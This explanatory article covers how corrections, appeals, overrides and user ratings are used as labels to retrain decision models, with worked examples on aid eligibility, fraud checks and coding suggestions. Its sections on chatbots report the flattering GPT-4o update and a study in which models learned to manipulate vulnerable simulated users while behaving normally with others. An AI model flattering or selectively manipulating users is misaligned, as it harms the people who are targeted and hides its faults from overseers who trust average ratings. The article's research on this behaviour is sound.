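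Retraining on overrides can therefore help at first and harm later. If staff catch 80 percent of errors and wrongly reject 5 percent of good recommendations, their overrides improve the labels only while the model's error rate is above about 5.9 percent. Once retraining brings the error rate below that, overrides made at the same rates will make the labels worse.

An organisation can do better by choosing which overrides to retrain on. When intensive-care clinicians marked alerts as inaccurate, reviewers usually agreed with them about allergies but never about drug interactions. Retraining on the allergy overrides would probably help, but retraining on the interaction overrides would teach the software to drop warnings that the reviewers thought clinicians should have heeded.

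Accepted recommendations are also poor labels, because staff saw the model's answer before deciding, and automation bias means that some would have chosen differently on their own. In an online experiment by McLaughlin and Spiess, participants made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with help from differently designed algorithms. They did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that people follow advice mainly when they are unsure, outperforming both people without help and every algorithm alone. A model retrained to agree with its users would move away from this design, because its advice would differ less and less often from what they already thought.

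### Two groups with the same errors

Labels can become more accurate overall while improving little for one group. Suppose an emergency-aid programme receives applications from two groups of 2,000 people with irregular incomes, and half of each group is eligible. The model refuses all 4,000 because its training data contained hardly any eligible people with such incomes. Of the 1,000 people wrongly refused in each group, 20 percent appeal in group A and 2 percent in group B. Assume for simplicity that reviewers are always right and that nobody appeals a correct refusal.

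The programme relabels the successful appellants as eligible, leaves everyone else labelled ineligible and retrains the model. The programme approves anyone whose estimated chance of being eligible is at least 5 percent, because refusing someone in need does so much harm. The model can distinguish the groups by postcode.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals in the first year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
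| Successful appeals | 200 | 20 |
| Share labelled eligible after the corrections | 10% | 1% |
| Decision after retraining | Approve everyone | Refuse everyone |
| Wrongful refusals in the second year | 0 | 1,000 |
| Wrongful approvals in the second year | 1,000 | 0 |
| Successful appeals in the second year | 0 | 20 |

After one round of retraining, the model estimates that people in group A are ten times as likely to be eligible as people in group B, although half of each group is eligible. The model makes 2,000 wrong decisions in each year, but successful appeals fall by 91 percent, from 220 to 20, which looks like a large improvement.

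Further rounds won't help group B. If another 20 of its members appeal successfully in the second year, the programme will have 40 eligible labels among 4,000 applicants, which is still 1 percent. Group A's wrongful approvals will cause no complaints, so the programme will record all 2,000 approvals as correct.

The result depends on the model's inputs and its approval threshold. If the inputs did not distinguish the groups, the model would estimate that 5.5 percent of people were eligible (220 of 4,000) and would approve both groups, so group B would benefit from group A's appeals. Removing the postcode would achieve this only if no other variable, such as the language of the application, identified the group. At the more usual threshold of 50 percent, the model would still refuse both groups despite group A's 200 successful appeals.

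### When the model labels its own decisions

If an organisation counts every unchallenged decision as correct, it is using the model's own output as the label. Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, analysed what happens when a decision-maker retrains on such labels each year while applicants adapt to the previous year's model. For example, college applicants may learn what the model rewards and prepare accordingly.

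They illustrate the process with a training set of four people, two of them labelled qualified. Four new applicants improve their applications, and the model accepts and labels all four as qualified, although only three are. College staff also label two other people, one of them as qualified. The new training set has ten people, seven of them labelled qualified, so the next model accepts a larger share of applicants, and the share rises again the year after.

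Under their assumptions, the acceptance rate rises every year, while the share of applicants who are truly qualified can fall. If staff label too few applicants compared with the model, the model eventually accepts everyone. In several of their experiments, the acceptance rate approached 100 percent when staff supplied one label for every 20 from the model.

These results depend on applicants being able to change what the model measures. A patient, for example, can't easily change her diagnosis to suit an insurer's model. When people can't adapt, the acceptance rate may not rise, but each year's retraining still uses the model's existing mistakes as labels, and a few corrections may not outweigh them.

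### Correcting for people who did not object

The simplest remedy is to stop treating silence as an answer. In the aid programme, the 220 successful appellants are known to be eligible, and the other 3,780 refused applicants are unknown. Statisticians call training on such data positive-unlabelled learning. In 2008 Charles Elkan and Keith Noto showed that if every positive case has the same chance c of receiving a label, then

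chance of being eligible = chance of being labelled eligible / c

In the example, 220 of the 2,000 wrongly refused people appealed, so c is 11 percent across both groups. But the groups had different chances of receiving a label, which breaks the assumption. The next table shows the eligible share each method would estimate.

| Method | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 50% | 50% |
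| Count silence as a correct refusal | 10% | 1% |
| Treat silence as unknown, with one reporting rate for everyone | 91% | 9% |
| Use each group's own reporting rate | 50% | 50% |
| The same, but with group B's rate wrongly estimated at 4% | 50% | 25% |
| Review 100 random refusals from each group | about 40–60% | about 40–60% |

Treating refusals that nobody appealed as unknown raises both estimates but leaves group A's ten times as high as group B's. Giving more weight to people from groups that rarely appeal removes the gap. Each successful appeal from group A then counts as 5 wrongful refusals and each one from group B as 50. Estimating how often wrongly refused people in each group appeal generally requires an audit or repeat reports, and a small error in a low rate changes the result a lot. Chance also affects the result. If 24 people from group B happened to appeal instead of 20, the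 group's estimate would rise from 50 to 60 percent.

Weighting can also fail in practice. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried to correct for the fact that investigators see only suspicious payments by giving less weight to the kinds of payment that investigators were most likely to check. This made the model's alerts less accurate, because those payments were also the most likely to be fraudulent, and the correction reduced the influence of the cases needed to train the model. The same correction worked when the researchers instead selected random payments above €500, because selection then depended on a recorded fact, the amount, rather than on whether the payment was fraudulent.

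With a random sample, the programme does not need to estimate reporting rates. The reviewers should not know what the model recommended or whether the person appealed, since either could influence them. The programme could train on half of the sample and keep the other half to test the new model. If it tested the model by counting appeals, it would repeat the mistake in the example and conclude that retraining had worked.

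Random checks also find errors that nobody would report. *FAA Framework* (2025), a paper on using language models to investigate card fraud, calls random sampling of transactions crucial for finding new kinds of fraud that existing models miss. But Dal Pozzolo and colleagues thought investigators would ignore requests to check payments just to improve the data, because each unsuspicious payment they checked would mean checking one fewer suspicious one.

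*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) estimates how this trade-off affects workload. Its framework automates a decision only if random checks show that its error rate is low enough, and sends everything else to staff. In tests with simulated checks on three public data sets, covering two kinds of payment and cryptocurrency transactions, the checks justified automating 67 to 84 percent of decisions if error rates stayed constant. Staff still had to review 24 to 46 percent of all cases, because they also checked some of the automated ones. With too few checks, the evidence took too long to accumulate, while too many used up the time that automation was supposed to save.

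Deng also proves that even with random checks, a company can't estimate its current error rate unless it assumes a limit on how quickly that rate could have changed since the last checked payments. The labels for today's payments have not arrived, so the data would look the same whether every automated decision made today was right or every one was wrong.

Reviewers cannot supply the correct label when the selective labels problem hides the outcome. To observe it, a lender would have to approve a random few of the people it would otherwise refuse, as in the payment example, and accept some losses. A court could not ethically detain or release people at random to get better data.

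### Learning from experts who agree

Agreement among experts is another possible source of labels where outcomes are missing. Maria De-Arteaga, Artur Dubrawski and Alexandra Chouldechova proposed this method in 2018. If experts consistently make the same decision about a certain kind of case, the method treats that decision as the right answer even though nobody observed the outcome. Where experts differ, it relies on observed outcomes.

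Usually only one caseworker or physician decides each case, so their decisions can't be compared directly. In later work, De-Arteaga, Vincent Jeanselme and their co-authors dealt with this by training a model to predict the experts' decisions and estimating how much each expert's past cases had influenced each prediction. If the model predicts with confidence that a family needs an investigation, and the prediction draws on many workers' decisions, the workers probably agree about such families. If the prediction depends mostly on one worker's decisions, it may reflect only that person's habits. In tests with simulated clinical decisions and real child-welfare data, combining the experts' decisions with outcomes in this way gave better predictions than using either alone.

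A hospital could apply the idea to overrides. If 30 physicians each dismiss the same warning for patients who have taken the drug safely for years, their agreement is a good reason to retrain the model, but 30 dismissals by one physician are not.

The method assumes that experts who agree are right, which may be false. The two pairs of reviewers who judged interaction alerts had close agreement within each pair, but the pairs reached very different conclusions about similar overrides. Experts may also agree because they share a prejudice or because they all saw the same recommendation. Decisions made before the model was introduced, or while its output was hidden, are better evidence of independent agreement.

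### From a complaint to the faulty training data

The methods so far change the label of the disputed case. A complaint can also help engineers find older mistakes in the training data that caused the error. *Complaint-driven Training Data Debugging for Query 2.0* (Wu, Flokas and colleagues, 2020) presents Rain, a system built for this purpose.

In one example, a marketing company predicts which of a retailer's customers are about to leave, using training data collected from the retailer's website. When the retailer adds a step to its checkout, the data becomes inaccurate, and the retrained model underestimates how many customers will leave. The retailer knows nothing about the training data, but it sees the predicted number drop suddenly on a chart and complains that it should be higher.

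Rain looks for the smallest set of training records whose removal would resolve the complaint. Testing every set would mean retraining the model too many times to be practical, so Rain uses influence functions, which estimate how removing one record would change the model without retraining it. It removes the most suspicious records, retrains and repeats. In tests on four data sets with known faults, it found a larger share of the faulty records than the methods it was compared with. Methods that ignored complaints did badly when many records contained the same kind of mistake, because the mistake then looked normal.

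Rain assumes the complaint is right. If the retailer's customers really had become more loyal, Rain would remove accurate records until the model produced the number the retailer expected. An insurer that used Rain on mistaken appeals would damage its data in the same way.

In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) used written descriptions of errors to decide what new data to collect. They trained a model to detect whether people in photographs were wearing glasses, which it did with over 99 percent accuracy, and paid online workers to describe why it had failed on particular pictures. Ten AI practitioners then used a visual tool to look for patterns in the descriptions and test them on similar pictures. Retraining the model with more examples of the problems they found improved its performance.

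This approach needs many reports of the same fault, because a single error may be a fluke. The reports don't have to be representative, since engineers check each suspected pattern with new data before they retrain. The approach works best when people can see both the input and the output and judge the output for themselves, as anyone can when a model labels whether a person in a photograph is wearing glasses. It works less well for credit scores, because few borrowers can tell why theirs is wrong.

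The reason for a correction can be more useful than the corrected label. Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates*, distinguish feedback about particular cases from feedback about how the model should behave in general. For example, an official might say that a project should be more likely to get funding if it serves a larger population. Developers could add training examples that follow this rule, penalise the model for breaking it, or allow only models that satisfy it. An appeals department that records only "reversed" gives its engineers one new label. If it also records a reason, such as "the applicant's income was seasonal", they could use it to improve thousands of decisions.

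### The flattering GPT-4o update

Chatbot users can object to a response by pressing a thumbs-down button. Developers can turn these ratings into a reward, a score that the model is trained to increase. This can go wrong, as it did with the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which users ridiculed for its flattery.

In an account published that May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. The company believed that the changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. It did not blame the ratings alone, though it believed that they can favour more agreeable answers.

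Users have little reason to report flattery, much as they have little reason to appeal an error in their favour. Someone who is told that her bad business plan is brilliant has no reason to press thumbs-down, and if she loses her savings a year later, she is unlikely to go back and change her rating. An honest answer may get a thumbs-down because it was unwelcome, and retraining on these ratings would then treat that answer as the mistake.

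OpenAI had tried the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it, before releasing it. This test could not reveal the problem because it measured the same short-term approval that the new reward encouraged. Some of the company's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results, and none of its release checks tested specifically for flattery. An independent check, such as having experts rate a random sample of answers for accuracy, would have been more likely to reveal the fault.

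Average ratings can also hide harm to a few people. In a study first published in 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. Real users may respond differently, but the result is a reason to test separately how a retrained model treats vulnerable people.

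### Corrections and rejected suggestions

Users also correct a model during a conversation, for instance by writing "no, I meant last year's figures". Such a correction identifies the error, which a thumbs-down does not. In 2025, Yuhan Liu, Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi studied these replies in two large collections of real chats. Training on what users had said improved a model's answers to short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones. The usefulness of a correction also depended heavily on the quality of the user's original request. If the request was vague, the correction might show only that the user had left something out.

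Rejections can work better when people know exactly what they want. The coding tool Cursor suggests the next change to a program, and the programmer accepts it with one key or keeps typing. In September 2025 the company described retraining its suggestion model on these choices. In its example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25 and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

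0.75·p − 0.25·(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion therefore raises the model's expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. This creates an incentive to make no suggestion when acceptance is less likely, which a reward for acceptances alone would not.

Cursor reported that its new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. Programmers therefore probably accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions as the main benefit.

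A programmer's accepting a suggestion doesn't prove that the code is correct. She can see immediately whether it does what she had in mind, but she may accept code with a security flaw that goes unnoticed for months. Retraining on her choices is likely to make suggestions more relevant, but to make them more secure, the company would need labels from tests or security experts.
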